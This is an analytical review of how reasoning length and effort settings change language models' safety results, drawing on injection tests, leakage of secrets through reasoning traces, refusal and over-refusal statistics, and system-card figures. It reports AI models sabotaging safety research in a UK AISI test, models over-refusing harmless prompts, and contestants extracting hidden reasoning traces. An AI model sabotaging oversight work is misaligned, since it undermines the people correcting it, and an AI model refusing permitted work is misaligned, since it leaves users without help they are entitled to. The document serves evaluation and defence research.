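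A model's reasoning can also trigger actions directly if the model can call other software while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated this with 750 cases in which planted text tries to trigger such a call. The resistance of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% with 100 tokens of reasoning to about 87% with 8,000. Hiding the reasoning trace would not have helped, because a call takes effect even if no one reads the trace. The evidence is preliminary, since the models had no built-in ability to make calls while reasoning and learned the format from the prompt. The perfect result at 100 tokens may also reflect too little room to make a call.

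Hiding a trace does not always protect it either. Wu and colleagues cite a public contest in which participants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some services show customers a summary of the trace instead, but a summary can repeat the secret. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answers but often did in its reasoning summaries.

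### Do any models change places?

Wu and colleagues plot a curve for each model, but they analyze only individual models and the average of all 12. They don't compare the models' order at different budgets or test whether any lead is larger than chance would produce, so their results don't establish that the ranking reverses.

There is some reason to expect the models' order to hold as the reasoning budget grows. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose that extra reasoning mainly helps models that already resist an attack fairly well. They tested this with images subtly altered to mislead a model. One reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers trained its image-processing part to cope with such alterations, after which it gained much more. If this pattern held for injected text, a larger budget would widen the gaps between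 models without reversing their order.

Jia and colleagues' results don't follow that pattern. They took 117 points at which an agent in the banking simulation had just read a planted instruction. From each point, they let several models continue four or eight times, with reasoning off and with reasoning on. The table gives the percentage of continuations in which the model took an action for the attacker, so lower is safer.

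| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B (Nvidia) | 6 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 44 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 60 | 38 |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 94 | 69 |

Nemotron is the safest of the four models with reasoning off, but Qwen3-8B overtakes both Nemotron and Gemini to become the safest with reasoning on. The paper doesn't statistically compare Qwen3-8B with either model. However, in a rough calculation from its figures that treats the 117 starting points as independent, Qwen3-8B's gaps with both models are larger than chance would usually produce, whether reasoning is off or on. These reversals are the best evidence in these experiments that the amount of reasoning can change which model is safer.

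This test has limits, though. In a second simulation, based on a workplace chat service, Qwen3-8B was safer than Gemini in both modes (78% versus 83% with reasoning off, 67% versus 98% with it on). All the starting points came from runs of Qwen3-8B without reasoning, so the other models had to continue from a history they had not written. Nemotron's 6% may also partly reflect the model being unable to carry out the attacker's instruction, as o1-mini seems to have been at its lowest level. Switching reasoning on is a much larger change than tightening a limit, so the test can't be used to find a crossover budget.

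Smaller changes in reasoning may matter less. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that first attempts to attack OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort and 17.6% at high effort. A 1.8-point difference could reverse the order only of models that were already nearly tied.

Ahrend and colleagues varied the token limit, and OpenAI's o3 seems to have gone from leaking personal details least often to leaking them most often. With a limit of 345 tokens, o3 leaked them in 14.4% of runs, compared with 46.7% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53.3% for DeepSeek-R1. With 1,035 tokens, o3 leaked them in 56.7% of runs, while the other two models' rates did not change.

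The researchers attribute o3's low early figures to replies that the limit cut off. Such replies lowered reasoning models' scores in mathematics, but a secrecy test counts them as successes. A tight hard cap can therefore make a model appear to protect a secret when it only failed to answer, so secrecy scores measured under a cap should be reported with the truncation rate.

The evidence for the other half of this reversal is also weak. At a limit of 1,035 tokens, o3 leaked data in only nine more runs than Llama, out of 90 each. In the paper's main experiment, which did not vary the limit, Llama leaked the same six kinds of data in 98% of runs with step-by-step prompting and o3 in about 56%. The paper attributes the differences between its two experiments to the choice of data, but that can't explain a difference that appears on the same six kinds.

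### Who will read the trace

A cap on reasoning can make a model safer or less safe, depending on whether users see that reasoning. If they see only the answer, a tight cap removes reasoning that helps the model resist injections and keep secrets. If they also see the trace, the cap limits how much the model can reveal there.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that Qwen3 8B leaked protected records in 55% of its answers with reasoning off and 42% with reasoning on. When leaks in the reasoning trace also counted, 65% of replies with reasoning on leaked records. For this model, turning reasoning on is therefore safer if the operator hides the trace, and turning it off is safer if the operator shows the trace. Instructing the model not to repeat personal data while reasoning did not significantly reduce the leaks that appeared only in the trace.

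Other experiments found the same difference between answers and traces. In tests of personal assistants, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found in *Leaky Thoughts* that larger reasoning budgets made final answers more cautious but increased leakage in the traces. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports that turning reasoning on lowered leakage in four models' final answers from 89.4% to 81.4%, but that some sensitive conclusions appeared only in the trace.

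People other than a service's users can sometimes read a model's reasoning traces. Ahrend and colleagues count anyone who later gains access to stored logs or debugging tools as a possible attacker, so an operator who hides traces from customers but stores them still has to protect them. A safety test that covers only the answers would miss this risk. In the *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM* experiments, Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked anything in its answers, but half of its replies exposed protected records when the reasoning traces were included.

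## Refusing harmful requests when reasoning is cut short

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning length made almost no difference to how often Qwen3-8B refused harmful requests. Two studies seem to disagree about whether this holds in general. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that models have usually settled on refusing or complying early in the reasoning trace. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that more reasoning prevented many harmful answers when the model had to work out the harmful aim for itself.

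### Compliance and over-refusal

Ri and colleagues tested four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful prompts. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on these, so they added 2,885 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For example, such a prompt might ask how to kill a frozen computer program. *Over-refusal* means refusing one of these harmless prompts. Four classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. The table gives the results, in percent, when the models reasoned for their usual length.

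| Model | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 86.9 | 6.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (Allen Institute for AI) | 70.6 | 21.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning (Microsoft) | 47.3 | 38.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 26.5 | 44.9 |

Among the four models, those that complied with fewer harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, without exception. Which model is best therefore depends on how much over-refusal matters to the operator, even when reasoning is not limited.

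Compliance was high because the researchers chose difficult prompts. Of the 2,500 prompts, 2,000 were jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for example as fiction. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, Qwen3-8B complied only 11.9% of the time.

### Predicting the answer from the first token

A network represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. Ri and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using the list for the first token of each reasoning trace.

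Across the four models, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen refusal than to a randomly chosen compliant answer, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. When the probe had to give a yes-or-no prediction, it was right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and compliant answers weighted equally. A similar probe that had only the first word of the trace did little better than chance. The information that predicted refusal appeared in the network just as it finished processing the prompt.

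Even so, the reasoning may affect the answer. A teacher can often predict which pupils will solve a problem, but the pupils still have to work it out. A stronger test is to shorten the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

### Cutting the traces

For each prompt, the researchers generated eight reasoning traces and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then had the model write eight final answers from each cut trace. If *q* is the share of those eight answers that are refusals, the measure of disagreement is

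4 × q × (1 − q).

This measure of disagreement is 0 if all eight answers agree, 0.44 if one differs, and 1 if they split four to four. If each answer were a coin toss, the average would be 0.875. With only 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2 for every model, and it fell further as the traces got longer. Since one dissenting answer gives 0.44, all eight answers must have agreed for more than half of the traces cut at 20%.

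But the disagreement measure compares answers only with others from the same shortened reasoning trace. If all eight of a model's answers complied after 20% of the reasoning and all eight refused after 100%, disagreement would be zero at both points even though the decision had reversed. The refusal rates at each length are therefore more informative, and they did change. For three of the models, more reasoning tended to increase compliance with harmful and harmless prompts alike. GPT-OSS-20B instead refused more of both. Forcing the models to reason past their normal stopping point made little further difference.

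Ri and colleagues also compared reasoning with no reasoning, using 32 answers per prompt in each mode. The majority decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts, and they conclude that reasoning mostly trades one kind of mistake for the other. That seems right, but a change in up to 30% of decisions is not small for an operator considering turning reasoning off.

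Shorter reasoning should narrow the gap in harmful compliance between GPT-OSS-20B and the other three models, because it makes GPT-OSS-20B more compliant and the others less so. However, the gaps are at least 16 points at full reasoning length, and the paper doesn't discuss whether any of the curves cross, so these results don't show that the models' ranking changes.

Keeping 20% of a trace differs from capping tokens because the number of tokens kept depends on the trace's length. It is 60 tokens for a 300-token trace and 2,000 for a 10,000-token trace. A cap of 300 tokens would leave the shorter trace whole and cut the longer one to 3%. An operator can't set a limit of 20% in any case, because no one knows the full length until the model has finished. The models in this experiment also always got to write an answer after the cut, which a hard cap doesn't guarantee. The results suggest that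 a forced answer after brief reasoning is usually consistent, but they don't show how many tokens are enough.

The content of a trace can matter more than its length. The researchers had three other language models label sentences in a sample of traces as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched sides, and 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answer. But starting Olmo's traces with "Let's think about safety first" reduced its compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 30.7% and raised its over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.1%.

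### Harm that a model has to piece together

Fu and colleagues started with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. In one condition, they placed the full request within a longer text. In the others, the text contained only scattered pieces of information, none of which stated the whole request, and the user's final question was neutral. The text was up to 64,000 tokens long and consisted mostly of unrelated passages from books. Another language model judged whether each response fulfilled the original request, and those that did not counted as safe.

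When the request appeared in full, 15 models gave safe responses 95% to 100% of the time on average, depending on the length of the text. When they had to piece the request together from scattered parts, they gave safe responses 55% of the time on average with no added text and 42% with 64,000 tokens. Piecing the parts together was not too hard, since three of the models did so correctly at least 95% of the time with harmless information scattered in the same way.

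The researchers varied the reasoning effort of only two models, both from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to the scattered requests.

| Model | Length of text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | No added text | 72 | 91 | 92 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64,000 tokens | 12 | 40 | 63 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16,000 tokens | 7 | 60 | 76 |

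Without added text, almost all of the benefit came from the step from low to medium effort. In the longest texts, high effort added another 23 points, and more than a third of the responses were still unsafe. (The paper also says that low effort averaged 27.0% over three text lengths. That can't be right, because 72% and 12% at two of the lengths would bring the average to 28% even if the third were zero.)

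Reasoning at low effort was very short, averaging 311 characters, or roughly 50 words, for GPT-OSS 20B, compared with 3,884 characters at high effort. In 73% of its low-effort responses and 13% of its high-effort responses, the model combined the pieces and answered without recognizing that the result was harmful.

The figures also imply that whether GPT-OSS 120B is safer than GPT-4o mini depends on its reasoning effort, a reversal the paper doesn't discuss. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that writes no separate reasoning trace, gave safe responses to 34% of the scattered requests in the longest texts, compared with 12% for GPT-OSS 120B at low effort and 63% at high effort. A rough calculation suggests that both gaps are larger than chance would usually produce, even if only the 100 original requests count as independent.

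This is direct but limited evidence that the amount of reasoning can change which of two models gives fewer harmful answers. The reversal is between an ordinary model and a reasoning model, like the one between LLaMA and GPT-OSS on GSM8K. It also disappears without the added text, where GPT-OSS 120B was far safer than GPT-4o mini (33%) even at low effort. GPT-4o mini's score may also be partly due to its being less capable, because a response that gets the procedure wrong or leaves half of it out counts as safe. GPT-4o mini was not among the three models the researchers checked with harmless information.

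### Classifiers that reason in one sentence

Many services use a second, smaller model to screen requests and responses for harmful content. The longer this classifier reasons, the longer users wait for each reply. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to classify content after reasoning at different lengths. They had a larger model write traces of about 300 tokens explaining why each example was harmful or harmless, then condense each trace to one sentence of about 15 tokens.

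They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On standard safety benchmarks, full reasoning traces and single-sentence reasoning both scored 0.841, and a version with no reasoning scored 0.832. Compared with no reasoning, screening took 171% longer with full traces and 35% longer with single sentences.

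Longer reasoning helped when the classifier had to apply a policy that differed from the one it had learned. The full-trace version scored 0.878 on these tests and the one-sentence version 0.854. All of this gap came from one benchmark, CoSA, whose policies may depart from the usual rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal setting. The two versions tied on the other benchmark. In a second pair of classifiers, trained on different data, the full-trace version also did better on unfamiliar policies, scoring 0.861 against 0.843.

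Newer work finds even less benefit from reasoning on the standard tests. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same examples with and without reasoning. The F1 scores were 81.35 out of 100 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Generating the reasoning again changed only about 5% of the verdicts. Na warns that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar tie for classifiers that handle both images and text.

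These classifiers learned to reason briefly, so the results don't show what happens when a cap interrupts a model that learned to reason at length.

### Is plain harm the difference?

Short reasoning may be enough when the harm is plain in the request but not when the model has to infer it, which would reconcile all three sets of results. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the models rarely fulfilled requests that appeared in full, and extra effort helped most when the pieces of a request were hardest to combine. Wu and colleagues' flat refusal curve came from requests that stated their aim openly. Similarly, Qwen3-8B solved 93% of grade-school math problems with reasoning switched off but needed reasoning for its best scores on harder logic tasks.

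The explanation fits Ri and colleagues' results less well. Most of their harmful prompts were jailbreaks, so the harm was often not obvious, yet longer reasoning made three of the four models more compliant. Short reasoning also wasn't enough for reliable refusal, since Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful prompts even after reasoning in full. More reasoning may help little once a model has formed a judgment from the prompt, right or wrong.

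The classifier results also suggest a slightly different explanation. The CoSA tests were difficult because the rule was unfamiliar, not necessarily because the harm was hidden. Wu and colleagues likewise suggested that reasoning helped against injected instructions because the prompt contained a rule for the model to apply. Perhaps reasoning helps whenever the model has work to do before it can judge the request, such as combining scattered facts or applying a new policy.

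The difference between the studies could also come from the choice of models. GPT-OSS-20B was the only one of Ri and colleagues' four models that refused more when it reasoned more, and GPT-OSS is the only family whose effort Fu and colleagues varied. Higher effort may make these models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Fu and colleagues don't report over-refusal at different effort levels, but another of their tests shows that it can rise along with safe responses. Safety training raised a small DeepSeek model's rate of safe responses to the scattered requests from 34% to 82%, but it also raised over-refusal from 1.6% to 41.2%.

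A better test would give Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B the same harmful requests, both whole and in scattered pieces, along with harmless counterparts, at several fixed token budgets. If the explanation is right, a smaller budget should weaken both models' refusals only a little when the request is whole and much more when it is scattered. Without such a test, the explanation is plausible but unproven. An operator whose model reads long documents still has reason to be careful with low reasoning effort, because both GPT-OSS models did so badly in that setting.

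### When an empty reply counts as safe

Capability tests usually count an unfinished answer as wrong. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen models that sometimes never stopped reasoning and so scored close to zero on benchmarks. A harm test can instead count an unfinished answer as a pass, because an empty response contains no harmful help. The secrecy test that o3 seemed to pass under a tight limit is an example.

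Under a hard cap, the accuracy formula of Nie and colleagues then takes a simpler form. *F* is again the share of replies that finish, and *H* is the share of finished replies that are harmful. If every unfinished reply counts as harmless,

measured harm = F × H.

Suppose that model A finishes 95% of its replies and 10% of those are harmful, while model B finishes 23% and 30% of those are harmful. If unfinished replies count as harmless, the measured harm rate is 9.5% for A and 6.9% for B. B looks safer only because it finishes fewer replies, even though its finished replies are three times as likely to be harmful.

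Leaving out the unfinished replies can still make the harm rate look too low. A refusal can take one sentence, while a harmful answer may take several paragraphs, so a cap can cut off mostly harmful answers. Suppose a model would refuse 70 of 100 requests and comply with 30. If all the refusals fit under the cap but only 10 of the harmful answers do, the harm rate among finished replies is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, instead of 30%.

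An evaluator can instead report a range for the rate of harmful replies, counting every unfinished reply as harmless for the lower bound and as harmful for the upper bound. The range is 9.5% to 14.5% for model A. For model B, it is 6.9% to 83.9%, which shows that the test has hardly measured how often B gives harmful replies.

The error can also go the other way. If the judge checks whether the model refused, it may count an empty reply as compliance. The model would then look more dangerous on harmful requests and less prone to over-refusal on harmless ones. Ri and colleagues largely avoided both errors by allowing 16,384 tokens of reasoning and forcing an answer if the model hadn't finished by then. They had to force an answer for at most 0.88% of replies.

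Fu and colleagues used a lenient definition of "safe". Their judge rated responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. A response could contain clearly prohibited material and still get a 4 if it didn't directly fulfill the request. Incomplete answers could also count as safe. In principle, a hard token cap could therefore exaggerate the safety benefit of high effort, because longer traces are more likely to hit the cap and leave the answer incomplete. This probably didn't happen with GPT-OSS 20B, because its high-effort traces averaged only about 1,000 tokens.

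Truncation can also affect the text that a safety classifier receives. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a test in which the software passed only the first 1,000 characters of each text to the classifier. In one set of 300 long texts that each contained a harmful passage, this cut removed all the harmful material from 200. A classifier that labeled those 200 harmless would have correctly judged the text it received but missed the harmful passage in the full version.

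### Checking that the answers exist

A token limit can unintentionally cut off most of a model's answers. In June 2026, *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models in 12 languages who had invented things such as the radio and the telephone, and allowed 1,500 output tokens per question. GLM-5.1, a reasoning model from Z.ai, gave a complete answer about 23% of the time, and MiniMax-M2.7 did so about 80% of the time. Their other answers were cut off or empty because the reasoning had used up the tokens.

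The researchers noticed the problem, turned reasoning off for both models and doubled MiniMax-M2.7's limit. The share of complete answers rose to about 95% for GLM-5.1 and 99% for MiniMax-M2.7. The study was not about safety, but a harm test run with the original settings could have counted about 77% of GLM-5.1's replies as harmless.

Guey and colleagues recommend a brief check of how often each model completes its answers before a large run. For a safety test, evaluators should also keep "no complete answer" as a separate result, alongside refusals, harmless answers and harmful ones. They should record

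- the token limit, whether the reasoning and the answer share it, and what the software does when a model reaches it
- the truncation rate for each model, separately for harmful and harmless prompts
- how the judge scores empty and partial replies, and whether it receives each reply in full
- the over-refusal rate at the same limit as the harm rate.

Turning reasoning off was a reasonable fix for questions about inventors, but in a safety test it would change what the evaluator is measuring. In Ri and colleagues' experiment, turning reasoning off changed the majority decision on up to 30% of prompts. If customers will use the model with reasoning on, the evaluator should raise the limit or force an answer, then report how many replies needed either step.

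## Effort settings in commercial models

In Fu and colleagues' test of requests whose harmful aim a model had to piece together, GPT-OSS 120B was much safer at high effort than at low effort. Customers of commercial models can usually set the effort level too. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 describes effort as the primary control for the trade-off between intelligence, latency and cost, and recommends high as the usual default. A safety score measured at one effort level may not hold at another. Companies publish these scores in *system cards*, documents that describe how they tested a new model, but they report many of the scores for only one effort level or without stating the level.

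### How a model learns an effort level

The effort level often reaches the model as a line of text in its instructions, and Raschka, who writes about how language models work, expects developers to keep using this method. The words "reasoning effort: low" don't shorten anything by themselves, so the developer has to train the model to respond to them. A simple way would be to vary the line at random across training problems and score each reply by

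score = correctness − price per token × tokens used.

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the penalty per token is higher when the line specifies low effort. Suppose the penalty for 1,000 tokens is 0.2 at low effort and 0.01 at high effort. Training then favors another 1,000 tokens of reasoning only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points at low effort, or more than 1 percentage point at high effort.

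This scheme discourages token use but doesn't cap it. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, note that none of GPT-OSS's three effort levels specifies a target length. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that AI companies offer, Anthropic's models decide for each request when to reason and how much, so customers can't predict either precisely. Some models offer more direct control. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes a switch that turns reasoning off and a budget that developers can set.

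Higher effort can also make up for a smaller model size. In the discussion of Raschka's article on effort levels, a reader points to overlapping curves in which a smaller model at high effort sometimes does about as well as a larger one at low effort. A comparison of two models should therefore state the effort level used for each.

### Better reasoning or an earlier stop

A model at low effort may answer correctly with fewer tokens because its reasoning is more efficient per token, or only because it stops sooner. To separate these explanations, Carlon and colleagues compared two runs of the same question after the same number of reasoning tokens. If a run was unfinished at that point, they ended its reasoning and took the answer letter the model gave the highest probability, a form of forced answer. They used the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice set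 covering many subjects, with up to ten options per question.

The researchers tested GPT-OSS 20B and 120B at low, medium and high effort. When a low- or medium-effort run stopped, its answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than those of the high-effort run at the same length, across all eight comparisons (two models, two benchmarks and two lower effort levels). But the comparison favors lower effort because it is made when the lower-effort run has finished and the high-effort run is usually still working.

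They therefore also compared the runs at a fixed 512 tokens, where low and medium effort led by 2.8 to 19.0 points. They sorted the pairs into four groups, according to whether both runs had finished, neither had, or only one of them had. The total lead is then

lead = sum over the groups of (share of pairs × accuracy gap within the group).

For example, if only the lower-effort run had finished in 40% of pairs, and it was 30 points more accurate in those pairs, they would contribute 12 points to the lead. In the experiment, such pairs contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points, the largest positive contribution in every comparison. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed −1.0 to 3.2 points, and the accuracy gap within them was never clearly larger than chance.

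Lower effort did better at 512 tokens mainly because the model stopped sooner. High effort can be more accurate when the model can finish, so the better effort level depends on the deadline, as the better reasoning mode did for Qwen3-8B. An operator with a tight deadline should lower the effort instead of running the model at high effort and cutting it off.

Wrong answers from low and medium effort tended to be very confident. In 20.9% to 36.0% of the completed lower-effort runs, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000. The same was true of only 0.2% to 11.7% of the high-effort runs stopped at the same length. Log loss scores such probabilities as −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability of the correct option. It is 1.4 if *p* is one in four and 9.2 if *p* is one in 10,000, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many right answers. By this measure the high-effort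 runs did better in all eight comparisons, although they were less accurate. Lower effort did better in seven of the eight on the Brier score, which limits the penalty for any one answer. Some of the difference in confidence is expected because an unfinished run has often not settled on an option, but it still matters to an operator who uses the model's probabilities to decide which answers a person should check.

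The same study tested prompts that gave Qwen3-14B a token limit and an instruction to reason concisely. These prompts shortened typical traces by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit had little effect. When the stated limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace on GPQA-Diamond grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. The researchers could read the stated limit from the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, but mostly not after reasoning began. Accuracy at a fixed stopping point changed by 2 points or less.

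An instruction to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer worked better, raising MMLU-Pro accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, but accuracy also rose by 2.7 points in pairs of runs where neither finished, so the unfinished reasoning had improved too. At 2,048 tokens the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

These results concern only capability. As Carlon and colleagues say, their tasks contain no safety rule that could compete with getting the answer right.

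### What system cards report

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports some tests with reasoning both on and off. The table compares the settings in that card with those in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

| Card | Safety test | Setting reported |
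|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Injected instructions in coding and computer use | Reasoning on and off for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, only on for Fable models |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Injected instructions in a web browser | Reasoning on, high effort |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Refusing malicious computer tasks | Average of on and off for Opus and Sonnet, only on for Mythos |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Social bias | Off if the model allows it, otherwise on |
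| Claude Fable 5.1 | Guessing, and honesty under pressure | None named |
| Claude Opus 5 | Sabotage of safety research | "xhigh" effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | Guessing | None named |
| GPT-6 Astra | Harmful requests, jailbreaks and OpenAI's own injection tests | None named |
| Grok 4.20 | Refusals in chat | Two configurations, labeled SA and MA |
| Grok 4.20 | Injected instructions and harmful agent tasks | SA only |

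Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for its approach to safety evaluation.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five Claude models at "xhigh" effort by starting them partway through a task in which they were already sabotaging safety research. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 0.1% of cases and Mythos 5 in 13.6%. The difference is large at xhigh effort, but it doesn't show how either model would behave for a customer who uses a lower effort level.

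A comparison is harder to interpret when the models run at different effort settings. In the social bias test, Mythos 5.1 correctly answered 89.9% of the questions that supplied enough information, and Opus 5 correctly answered 82.1%. Mythos 5.1 reasoned before answering and Opus 5 did not, so the 7.8-point lead could come from the model or from the reasoning. In the test of malicious computer tasks, Opus 5's refusal rate of 93.75% is an average over both modes, so the rates for the two modes could be very different.

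A system card can also report the wrong setting. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, ran the coding and computer-use attacks for Anthropic. It found that runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used reasoning, because Anthropic's software had started turning it on by default. The September card corrects the error.

### Injected instructions with reasoning on and off

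In the corrected tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, so a lower figure is safer. "Checks" are additional software that inspects incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

| Test | Checks | Opus 5, reasoning on | Opus 5, off | Sonnet 5, reasoning on | Sonnet 5, off |
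|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 2.68 | 3.61 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Coding | Yes | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | No | 90.93 | 84.94 | 19.47 | 40.30 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Yes | 18.21 | 17.00 | 15.76 | 37.51 |
| Computer use | No | 0.18 | 3.57 | 2.25 | 4.86 |
| Computer use | Yes | 0.18 | 3.29 | 1.46 | 1.04 |

Reasoning made the models safer in most of these tests, as it did for most open models. However, while it halved the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5, it slightly raised the rate against Opus 5.

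Turning reasoning on or off changes which model is safer in two rows, both with the checks on. Against the stronger coding attacker, Sonnet 5 is safer than Opus 5 with reasoning on but less safe with it off. In computer use, Opus 5 is safer with reasoning on and Sonnet 5 is safer with it off.

Neither reversal is firmly established. In the coding test, Opus 5 leads by more than 20 points with reasoning off, but Sonnet 5 leads by only 2.5 with reasoning on. The smaller gap could be due to chance, because the test has only 40 scenarios and attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. In computer use, the successful attacks come from even fewer scenarios. With reasoning on, attacks succeeded in one scenario against Opus 5 and four against Sonnet 5. With reasoning off, they succeeded in five against Opus 5 and four against Sonnet 5.

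Some of the scores in the table also partly reflect answers from a different model than the one named. When a safety classifier flags a request to Opus 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the Opus 5 requests that got a valid response, and none of Sonnet 5's. Without the checks, the stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but Opus 4.8 produced all of the compromised responses, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

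The scores are useful to customers because they face this combination of models. But Jia and colleagues' results for Nemotron and Qwen3-8B are stronger evidence that reasoning changes which model is safer.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions that a model must answer from memory or decline. A model's guessing rate is the share of the questions it fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining:

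guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined).

In an invented example, a published comparison gives a rate of 50% for model A at maximum effort and 11% for model B at high effort.

Someone who plans to run model A at maximum effort and model B at high effort can use these figures directly. But the figures don't show how much of the 39-point gap comes from the models and how much from the effort levels. Effort probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap, but confirming this would require results for the same model at both levels.

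More effort could raise or lower the rate, because extra reasoning could help a model notice that it doesn't know a fact or help it find a plausible reason for a guess. Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that extra reasoning did not reliably help on questions that depend on knowledge, and describes the effect as "negative" scaling.

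The choice of score matters too. For the same test, Anthropic's cards report a net score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The table gives invented results for one model on 100 questions at two effort levels.

| Effort | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% | 0.30 |
| Maximum | 58 | 22 | 20 | 52% | 0.36 |

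The guessing rate is 12 points worse at maximum effort than at high effort, although the model gives only two more wrong answers. Most of the change comes from the drop in the number of questions it doesn't answer correctly. The model also gives eight more right answers, so its net score improves. A user who checks every answer might prefer maximum effort, while one who can't check might prefer high effort.

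Real models show the same conflict. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower than the older model's, but the difference was within the margin of error. Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but also gave more wrong answers. The cards don't include the effort level for these results, so it is unclear whether another level would change how the models rank.

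### Tasks where longer reasoning does harm

More effort does not always produce a better result. According to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than maximum effort. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*.

In the simplest test, the researchers told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. To lengthen the reasoning, they used phrases such as "think harder" and a stated token budget for Claude and open models, and effort levels for OpenAI's models. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with little or no reasoning to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. When the distractions were computer code,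 it fell to about 80%. In the reasoning traces, models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant material.

By contrast, OpenAI's o3 stayed about as accurate with more effort when the distractions were probability statements and became more accurate when they were code, although it was less accurate overall on the code version. A higher budget therefore narrowed the gap between the two models or reversed their order on these questions.

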